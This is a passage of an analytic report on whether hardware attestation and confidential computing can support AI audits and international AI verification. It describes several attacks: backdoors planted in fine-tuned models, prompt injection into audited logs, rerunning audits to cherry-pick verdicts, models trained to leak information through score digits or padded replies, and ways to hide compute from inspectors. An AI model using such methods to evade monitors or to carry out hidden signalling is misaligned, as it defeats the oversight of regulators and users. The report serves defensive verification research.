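Meta had not fixed a less serious flaw in how the system hashed model weights and prompts. The software hashed each file in a directory, sorted the hashes by file name and hashed the resulting list, but left out the names. Suppose reviewers approve a directory that contains an abandoned draft called old-prompt.txt and the real instructions in prompt.txt. The host could rename the draft prompt.txt and the real instructions unused.txt. The order stays the same, so the hash matches, but the model now follows the abandoned draft. Meta replied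 that these directories contain no code that the VM would run. That wouldn't reassure the regulator, because a different prompt can change a verdict without any new code.

The weights file is a risk to the company. Meta's servers loaded weights in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a file is loaded. If the regulator's pipeline did the same, the regulator could hide a program in its secret weights file to send the logs out, and the company would see only an approved hash. Meta moved to software that doesn't load models from pickle files, and the company should likewise insist on a format that can hold only numbers.

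Meta resolved 16 of the issues, partly resolved four, two of them of high severity, and left eight unresolved, none above low severity. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the idea of a TEE, and expects other systems to have the same problems. NCC Group also reviewed the service and found 21 issues, including an unnecessary network interface through which data could have leaked, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*.

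### From source code to a matching hash

A reproducible build lets reviewers check that the program the hardware measures came from the source code they read, because anyone who compiles that source gets exactly the same bytes. Ordinary builds of the same source often differ, for example because the compiler inserts the time or a folder name. An unmodified copy and a tampered one then both have unfamiliar hashes, so reviewers can't tell them apart by hash.

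Hess and colleagues describe how an employee could exploit this. The employee changes the program that starts the VM so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a system file's hash instead of all 32. The VM behaves normally, so tests don't reveal the change, and the new measurement goes into the public log along with a legitimate update. The employee then tries variations of a malicious file until one matches those 4 bytes. That takes about 2<sup>32</sup> (4.3 billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can easily make, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2<sup>256</sup>.

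Meta responded with automated builds and lists of approved components, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the full VM image when the review ended. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) says Meta will give eligible researchers the compiled programs that handle messages but keep the model weights and system prompts private, so researchers can't see the instructions the model follows.

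Smaller providers may measure less. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined the encrypted service of Venice, an AI provider. Venice's gateway compiles its code at start-up, using files stored from earlier runs, so the measurement doesn't identify the exact program that results. The attestation also doesn't show whether someone has added a key that gives administrators full access. The measured claims don't cover the model-serving software or the weights. Bednar still considers the attestation much better evidence than a provider's promise not to keep logs.

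For the audit, both sides' experts should build the pipeline separately and compare hashes before either side releases a key. They also need a list of everything the program reads after it starts. The program should either measure each item or treat it as if an attacker had written it.

### Genuine logs and complete logs

The attestation and the proof both refer to the logs by their hash, *h*. If the company edits its logs before computing *h*, every later check will succeed on the edited version.

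The regulator can make this harder by requiring a commitment every day, long before the company knows what an audit will look for. On day *t* the company would publish

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> ‖ *L*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the day's logs and a random string. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so the company can't quietly remove an entry from last March. It would have to falsify its logs on the day, guessing what a future regulator would ask.

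Daily hashes don't reveal an entry that the company never recorded. To find missing entries, the regulator could pose as an ordinary customer, send requests that break the rule and have the pipeline check that they appear in the logs. If the company leaves out 5 per cent of the entries that look like violations, the chance that all 60 of 60 such requests are logged is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so the regulator has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one omission. The company might recognise the test accounts, though, and the method can't detect undeclared computing elsewhere.

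Another approach is to get records from someone other than the company. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built *πCreds* to certify facts about people. Software in a TEE logs into an approved source, such as a bank or an email provider, and downloads the user's records over an ordinary encrypted connection. It gives them to a language model and signs the answer along with the prompt and the names of the sources. The user authorises the login but never handles the records, and the source doesn't have to change anything. The prototype ran on TDX and an H100 GPU in Google's cloud. It relied on a Google-signed token instead of Intel's quote, so Google replaced Intel as the root of trust.

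The regulator could use the same method to fetch billing records from the company's payment processor and compare them with the activity in the logs. A large bill with hardly any logged use would be suspicious. But billing records wouldn't show what the customers did.

Genuine records can also mislead a model, as Breckenridge and colleagues showed with Amazon purchases. Their model rated each person's knowledge of electronics on a ten-point scale. On unaltered histories of 20 purchases, worth $550 on average, its ratings differed from those of three leading models by 0.45 points. Adding misleading purchases found by a simple search raised the difference to 1.24 points for $20 and 1.75 points for $100. The researchers expect better attacks to raise it further. Authenticated sources therefore make deception cost money, but not very much in this case.

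### When the right model misjudges the logs

Matching weights show which model read the logs, but not how often it is wrong. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that runs an open-source guardrail in an Amazon Nitro enclave. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. The developer's private agent loads after the guardrail, and all its messages pass through the measured guardrail code. The enclave signs a hash of the user's message and the reply, so the user can check that the guardrail ran without seeing how the agent works.

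In their tests, one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, found 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. If the regulator's model did equally well on a similar mix of material, then for every 100 violations it would find 54 and also flag about 38 harmless entries. Each of these mistakes could come with a valid attestation. The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

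The regulator should therefore measure its model's error rate beforehand, on test logs whose correct labels it knows. *Attestable Audits* describes how outsiders can check such a test. The tester and the model's owner each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and signs one score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When the model later answers a user, another attestation links the reply to that score.

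The prototype could hold only a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. This version answered 51.4 per cent of questions on the MMLU knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for an uncompressed version that also had a longer context. The protocol lets an owner attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the copy's score may not apply to the original.

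The choice of model can matter as much as its average accuracy. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used language models to judge whether AI research agents had reported their numbers honestly. Each judge was consistent when it repeated a task, but the second passed twice as many submissions as the first. A regulator that tried two models could decide the verdict by choosing between them, so it should commit to a model before seeing any results.

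### How the weights were made

If the regulator had paid a cloud provider to fine-tune its model, the provider could have planted a backdoor, for example by training the model to answer "no" whenever a certain phrase appears. A hash of the finished weights would match the backdoored model, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, which addresses this gap. During training, the provider saves the model's state at intervals and sends the client hashes of the saved states. After training finishes, the client picks some blocks at random, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. A TEE recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved ones. The provider therefore has to commit to every block before it knows which ones the client will check.

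The chance of catching a provider that cheats depends on how widely the cheating is spread. If the provider has poisoned 10 per cent of the training data, checking a tenth of the blocks that take in data catches the poisoning 97.8 per cent of the time. If the provider has altered 10 per cent of the parameters in a single step, checking half of all the blocks catches the change only 50 per cent of the time.

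AFTune can also check a model's answers, but many models use a 16-bit number format in which rounding makes correct results vary enough between computers to hide a malicious change. The researchers therefore recommend at least 32 bits. They note that a provider answering live requests rarely has time to work out such a change. However, a cloud firm running an audit could spend hours on it.

### Instructions hidden in a genuine entry

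The company can also attack the regulator's model by putting instructions in the text the model reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. It only has to send its own service a request that contains an instruction to ignore violations. The request would be real and the company would log it on the right day, so checking hashes and signatures would not reveal a problem.

Authenticated sources helped in the Amazon experiment because a shopper can't write into a purchase history. When Breckenridge and colleagues let the attacker insert any text, the attacker could push the rating as far from the correct one as they liked, at no cost. Customers of an AI service write free text, so the company's logs resemble this second case.

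The regulator can limit the effect of planted instructions by having the model read each entry separately. In the earlier example, the model would flag 40 of 1,000 entries, and more than 10 flagged entries counts as a violation. One planted instruction might suppress the whole result if the model reads all the entries together. When the model reads them separately, an instruction affects only its own entry, so the company would have to plant text in at least 30 of the 40 to hide the violation. However, the model would then miss violations that show up only across several entries.

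Keeping the weights secret also helps, because the company could only test its tricks on a similar public model, and they might not work on the secret one. Proof-of-Guardrail's guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until an attack works.

### Ten runs and one published verdict

Now suppose that the company did break the rule and that the model wrongly clears such a company 10 per cent of the time. The cloud firm runs the audit ten times. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one run clears the company is

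1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65 per cent

and 22 runs would raise it to 90 per cent. The firm sends the regulator a favourable verdict and deletes the others. The quote is genuine and all the measurements match, because an ordinary quote doesn't include the number of earlier attempts.

AI developers face a similar temptation when they test their own models. According to *GardenBench* (2026), they often publish their evaluations selectively. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes items on unpublished "file drawer" results and on publishing the hash of a confidential test plan in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers announce beforehand which results would indicate a substantially higher risk. Fixing a plan in advance prevents developers from changing the test afterwards, but they can still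 run the same test again.

Repeating an audit helps a cheat only if something varies between runs. The model may choose words at random, or the operator may be free to reorder the entries. The regulator can fix the order in the measured program and derive the model's random seed from its own nonce *n* and the log hash:

seed = SHA-256(*n* ‖ *h*)

The integer version of the model gives identical results on any hardware, so ten runs would then produce the same verdict. An ordinary floating-point model might still change its answer because of rounding.

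If some variation is unavoidable, someone has to count the runs. The trust domain can't do this by itself, because it loses its memory when it stops, and the host can replace a counter saved on disk with an older copy. The count has to be somewhere that the host can't rewind, such as a public log that only accepts additions:

1. Before it decrypts anything, the measured program sends *n* and *h* to the log.
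2. The log's operator returns a signed entry number.
3. The program runs the audit and includes the entry number in the quote with the verdict.
4. The regulator looks up *n* and *h* in the log and asks for the verdict from every run it finds.

The public log must record the start of each run as well as its result. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* sends results to a public log, but a host that controls the network could block an unwelcome result before it got there. The paper lists rolling back a VM among the attacks it considers, yet its published protocol omits protection against replays. If the log records the start, a blocked result will show up as a run with no result. The cloud firm might blame a crash, so the regulator needs to decide in advance how many crashes it will accept.

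The regulator has its own, simpler way to count runs. Nobody can run the model without the key to its weights, so the regulator can release that key once and keep a record. But the company can't see that record, and a regulator determined to find a violation could rerun the audit until the model answered "yes". A public log protects the company from this, but both sides then have to trust the log's operator not to show them different versions. Hess and colleagues noted the same weakness in WhatsApp's log of approved software.

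### What the built systems cover and cost

The four systems attest different things, and each leaves out problems that would matter to the regulator.

| System | What the evidence covers | Reported cost | What its developers exclude or leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | Model, test code and test data behind one score | About 48 times the price per token of an ordinary GPU | A dishonest hardware vendor; blocked service; users who extract the model through prompts |
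| Proof-of-Guardrail | Guardrail code, the user's message and the reply | 25 to 38 per cent more delay; a server at 18.5 times the hourly price | Guardrail errors and jailbreaks; bugs in the measured code; outside AI services |
| πCreds | Model, prompt, data sources and answer | Little slowdown expected, based on earlier GPU benchmarks | Physical attacks; data sources that help the cheat |
| AFTune | Sampled blocks of training or inference | 11 to 36 per cent more training time for two language models | Attacks on the TEE; certainty, unless the client checks every block |

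The highest figure is a poor guide to current hardware because *Attestable Audits* ran its model on a processor without a GPU, at 1.84 tokens per second compared with 202 on a GPU. Its introduction gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but according to its price list, that is the ratio for a processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's estimate of the overhead with a confidential GPU is about five times, but NVIDIA later measured less than 8 per cent, which suggests that the estimate was too high.

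Proof-of-Guardrail's main limitation is its reliance on outside services. In the experiments, the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 both ran on other companies' servers, and the enclave only called them. The attestation shows which service the program contacted, but not which weights produced the answer. A regulator that put its filter in a trust domain and sent the log entries to a commercial model would have the same gap, and the model's provider would see them.

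### What a permitted verdict can reveal

The company agreed that the regulator would learn a one-word verdict, but it can't inspect the regulator's weights, so it can't tell what the verdict depends on. The regulator could train its model to answer "yes" whenever the logs mention a particular unreleased product. The verdict would still have the agreed format, and the attestation would confirm that the agreed model had produced it.

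Breckenridge and colleagues tested a version of this attack on the shopping data. They trained a model to give scores from 0 to 100 that ended in 0 for women and 5 for men, while staying within 5 points of the honest score. An observer who knew the code could identify the shopper's sex 55 to 65 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. When a model was free to ignore the honest score, the figure rose to 97 to 100 per cent. The researchers treat the lower figure as a minimum and expect a written explanation alongside the score to leak far more. A regulator that wants reasons as well as a verdict is therefore asking the company to accept a much larger risk.

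Small leaks also add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possibilities. If the regulator could choose which customers' logs each audit covered, it could ask about half of a million customers, then half of the remaining group, and so on, and find the one it wanted in 20 audits. This works even with an honest model, as long as only one customer broke the rule. The company should therefore negotiate limits on the number of audits and their overlap, which it can enforce using the public log of runs.

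An audit can leak information through more than its verdict. If the verdict can also be missing, each audit has three possible outcomes instead of two and can carry up to 1.58 bits. The answer's arrival time can carry more, unless the program always releases it at a fixed hour. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta employees could train a model to pad its reply with invisible characters whenever a message contained certain words. Anyone watching the encrypted traffic could then spot the long replies. Meta considered the impact low and had not fixed this when the review ended. Meta's October 2026 paper describes hiding the size of traffic on a different connection, between the service's coordinating software and any models that classify messages.

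According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the most reliable defence is to remove information that isn't needed to answer the question, because a model can't leak what it never receives. The company could replace customers' names with random labels before committing to the logs, although the regulator would then need another way to match entries with its test requests. An independent examiner could also run the secret weights on invented logs inside a TEE and look for odd answers. But if the hidden signal depends on a single product name, the examiner will probably miss it unless the invented logs include that name.

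## For which adversaries are the remaining assumptions acceptable?

The regulator's audit has so far run on a cloud firm's server. Ordinary cloud customers use the same technology to protect their data, and some researchers want states to use it to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The technical assumptions are the same in each case, but different people could break them.

### A customer, a regulator and a rival state

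A hospital that runs a model on patient records in a public cloud mainly fears a curious administrator, a thief with stolen credentials or another customer on the same machine. The cloud firm's technicians can reach the server, but the firm has little to gain from attacking one customer and much to lose if somebody reports it. The hospital has to assume that the firm guards its buildings and the chip maker guards its keys. Both assumptions are acceptable for most commercial data, since without a TEE the hospital would have to trust the firm with everything.

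Now suppose the company runs the regulator's audit on its own servers. The company already has the logs, so the TEE protects only the regulator's weights and the integrity of the verdict. It has to protect both from the company itself, which can open the server in private and has a strong reason to. An interposer costs less than $200, far less than a large fine. An ownership endorsement doesn't help, because the company would be vouching for itself. Trusting the chip maker is still fairly reasonable, unless the company designs its own chips.

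A state can attack in more ways because it controls its data centres before and after any inspection and can tamper with chips during delivery. If the chip maker is based in that state, the state may be able to order it to certify a false key. The secrets at stake are also more valuable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares the most sensitive information about AI workloads to the location of nuclear weapons.

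| | Customer and cloud firm | Regulator and company | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has physical access | The cloud firm's technicians | The company under audit | The state under inspection |
| Who could pressure the chip maker | Its government | Its government; perhaps the company, if it is a large buyer | Its government, which may be a party to the agreement |
| How long secrets must last | Often years; a lifetime for medical records | Until the regulator replaces its model, or appeals end | Possibly decades |
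| Assumptions that fail | Few, if the software hides its memory accesses | Physical security; endorsement by the owner | Physical security; honest chip makers; today's elliptic-curve encryption |

The regulator has legal powers that a state usually lacks. It can move the audit to a neutral data centre, send inspectors without notice or treat a refusal as a violation. The assumptions are therefore acceptable for the regulator only if the regulator, not the company, chooses where the machine is.

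### The case for building on commercial products

In work for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, Gloria Z argues that governments could build on products that companies already sell. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have designed private AI services around confidential VMs because customers want privacy. An auditor would check such a service in almost the same way a customer's app does. The companies therefore have a financial reason to solve many of the auditor's problems, for example by publishing software that outsiders can inspect.

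Another advantage of confidential computing is that it slows a model by only a few per cent. A full proof of every answer would take dozens of times the computation, so a government that required one instead would make most AI services uneconomic.

Gloria Z's strongest argument is that attestation could protect privacy. An overseer could use it to check that every request passes through approved safety filters, without reading anyone's conversations. This would address the common fear that society will have to accept mass surveillance as a "freedom tax" for AI safety. Citizens could also use attestation to check that their government was not misusing an AI system for surveillance.

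*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype confidential AI service that can report a user to the provider, but has to declare the report to the user first. In a test, the user and the provider retrieved identical reports, including the reasons, and the report didn't repeat the user's secret. But the model did the redacting, so a report from a different conversation might be less carefully redacted.

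In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for attestation as one layer of an international system. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on attested machines, and chips that missed a regular check-in would lose some capabilities. Older chips would remain outside the system for years. Gomes replies that the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals also allowed a long transition, and that door locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglar.

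Commercial demand mainly funds protection against commercial threats, though. Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little from making its product resist a hostile state. Intel and AMD, for example, already decline to treat interposer attacks as flaws.

### The case against relying on the chip

Sceptics object that the party under inspection owns the machine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed record of how its owner uses it, and that a host with full privileges can reset or forge the GPU's activity counters. They doubt that moving the monitoring into a TEE would solve the problem, because researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from its threat model.

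An inspector also can't easily check the chip itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the impurities that make a transistor work, or replace one piece of silicon inside a finished package, and no software update can repair either change.

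Ansari argues that even a state would find it impractical to open and edit thousands of chips one by one, so its more serious option is to compromise the supply chain. This argument is persuasive for attacks that alter each chip, but not for stealing keys, where one success can be enough.

Sceptics are right that the remaining assumptions are unacceptable when a company runs its own server or when the adversaries are rival states. Their case is much weaker for a hospital whose realistic alternative is an unprotected virtual machine.

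### One honest VM and a second, undeclared one

Even if none of the attacks in this report worked, an inspector could believe every attestation from a data centre and still miss a violation, because each attestation covers only one confidential VM. The host can start a second VM with a different model and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two VMs from each other, so the monitored VM can't detect the other one.

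The hospital has no reason to care about this gap, because the second VM never receives the hospital's keys. The regulator should care somewhat, since the company could serve forbidden customers from a VM whose logs never reach the audit. The gap may matter most to states, because an agreement to limit AI training depends on finding undeclared training.

Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the operator hides 1 per cent of this capacity, the hidden part performs

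0.01 × 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

A treaty that MIRI has proposed sets a strict threshold for training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The hidden GPUs would reach it in

10<sup>24</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100. Training rarely uses a GPU's full speed, so at 40 per cent of the maximum it would take about 290 days. But larger data centres leave more room. With 200,000 GPUs, 1 per cent is 2,000 GPUs, which at full speed would need less than six days.

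How large a gap is tolerable depends on the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the 100 hidden GPUs would need over three years to perform. But 100 old GPUs without attestation would be enough to break the strict limit, which weakens Gomes's argument about transition periods.

Requiring every GPU to attest would narrow the gap, but an operator could still restart a GPU between checks, use it for something else and return it to the approved state. An inspector would have to demand attestations often and at unpredictable times, and account for the time between them. The inspector would also need a complete list of GPUs.

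*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared work from the search for undeclared work. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs are genuine and comply with the rules. They also have to account for all the computing in known data centres and look for hidden ones. TEEs are most useful for checking the declared work.

### How the 2026 taxonomies rate TEEs

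In an April 2026 survey of hardware governance mechanisms, Ansari rates TEE attestation of AI workloads as requiring R&D before governments could depend on it. This is the third of four levels, after currently deployable and near-term and before speculative. Ansari considers the method a strong fit for domestic regulation and industry self-regulation, but applicable to agreements between states only with caveats. One reason for the rating was that confidential computing didn't yet cover several GPUs at once. That reason is weaker now that up to eight NVIDIA GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them, although a large training run uses thousands.

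*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates TEE attestation more favourably for inference. The September survey calls it near-term, or roughly two to three years away, because cloud firms already sell the components but the large AI services it examined don't offer attestation through their ordinary interfaces. The survey also rates 20 mechanisms against different adversaries. It rates TEE attestation as adequate against an operator of medium capability but only partly effective against a state-level one. It rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level operator and none as adequate.

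The rating for a medium-capability operator seems generous, given how cheaply TEE.fail extracts a key. The survey's estimate that zero-knowledge proofs of inference are five to ten years away may be too pessimistic. Anthropic released FlashProve two months after the survey, though few services would pay what it costs. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five.

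### Rerunning a random sample

An inspector can test declarations without trusting the chip that made them. The operator records the inputs, model and settings for each piece of work and publishes hashes of the records. The inspector later picks some at random, and a separate facility repeats the computation. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

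1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. The number of checks doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the method suits very large data centres. But if only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a false one. The regulator has an easier task here than a treaty inspector, because it can rerun the whole audit.

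The separate facility needs the original data and weights, so both sides must trust it not to leak them. *Attestable Audits* relies on an enclave for confidential tests of a declared model, but rival states would need stronger physical protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a trusted data centre could report only whether the repeated work matches the declaration, but that such a facility might require new hardware or very strict security.

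### Metering the electricity

Rerunning declared work can't reveal work that is missing from the records. A power meter might, because every computation uses electricity and the operator can't make a meter outside the chip under-report it. But the readings are hard to interpret because the same number of operations can use very different amounts of energy, depending on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage.

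Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could honestly cost between 1 and 1.5 units of energy each. The inspector has to accept a bill of up to 150 units. If the operator does the declared work for 100 units and can run hidden operations for 0.5 units each, the number it can hide is

100 × (1.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 100

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, a perfect meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machines' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a less precise number format that runs faster. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work could hide at least 41 per cent.

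The strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9 per cent. That is much better, but still almost six times the gap in Gloria Z's example. It is an upper bound, so a real operator might manage less, but an operator that could hide that much among 10,000 GPUs would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 20 days.

The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. When many GPUs train a model together, they work in a repeating cycle, so the building's power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data and found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute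 observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a simulation to test a monitor that learns what declared work looks like from a reference recording. Real data centres may be noisier than the simulation, and the operator may interfere with the recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while it is being made, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The inspector therefore has to control the recording as well as the meter.

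Monfared and colleagues propose timed challenges as another check. The inspector sends a GPU random matrices to multiply, and a late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else. A similar test estimates whether particular data is in the GPU's own memory. Neither test needs a trusted chip, but the researchers present the results as indications of activity, not proof.

### Watching the network cables

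A hidden training run is of little use if its owner can't get the model out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic so an inspector can later demand the data behind any hash and have the computation repeated.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters send each side a copy of the signals, which lets the operator confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. Messages could hide information in their timing or in arbitrary fields such as connection numbers, so the gateway releases messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random values that both sides help generate.

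The model's answers remain a serious leak. Small rounding differences between the original run and the rerun force the inspector to tolerate some variation in the words, and an operator could use that variation to carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak would be

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in less than three days, assuming that every GPU is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers. Software that gives exactly the same result each time could nearly eliminate the leak. The gateway still needs a full hardware demonstration, and its design assumes that data can't leave the building any other way, such as by radio or on a disk that someone carries out.

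### Hardware that both sides guard

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors follow a similar principle, that a state may be able to break a seal but shouldn't be able to hide that it did. An enclosure around a server could erase its keys if opened, and inspectors could check the enclosure for damage. This would make an interposer much riskier to install, although Baker and colleagues list suitable enclosures among the unsolved engineering problems.

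Rival states could also build a small computing cluster that both of them guard, and use it to rerun samples from their larger data centres. Neither would then have to trust an operator to protect the server. A backdoor in the chips could still falsify a result, but it could not easily send secrets out through cables that both sides monitored. TEEs would be a useful extra layer of protection, but the agreement would not have to depend on them.

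None of this equipment would find a data centre that a state had kept secret. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Ansari adds chip registries and infrared images that show a building's heat. The human sources need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the secret site and how loyal those people are.
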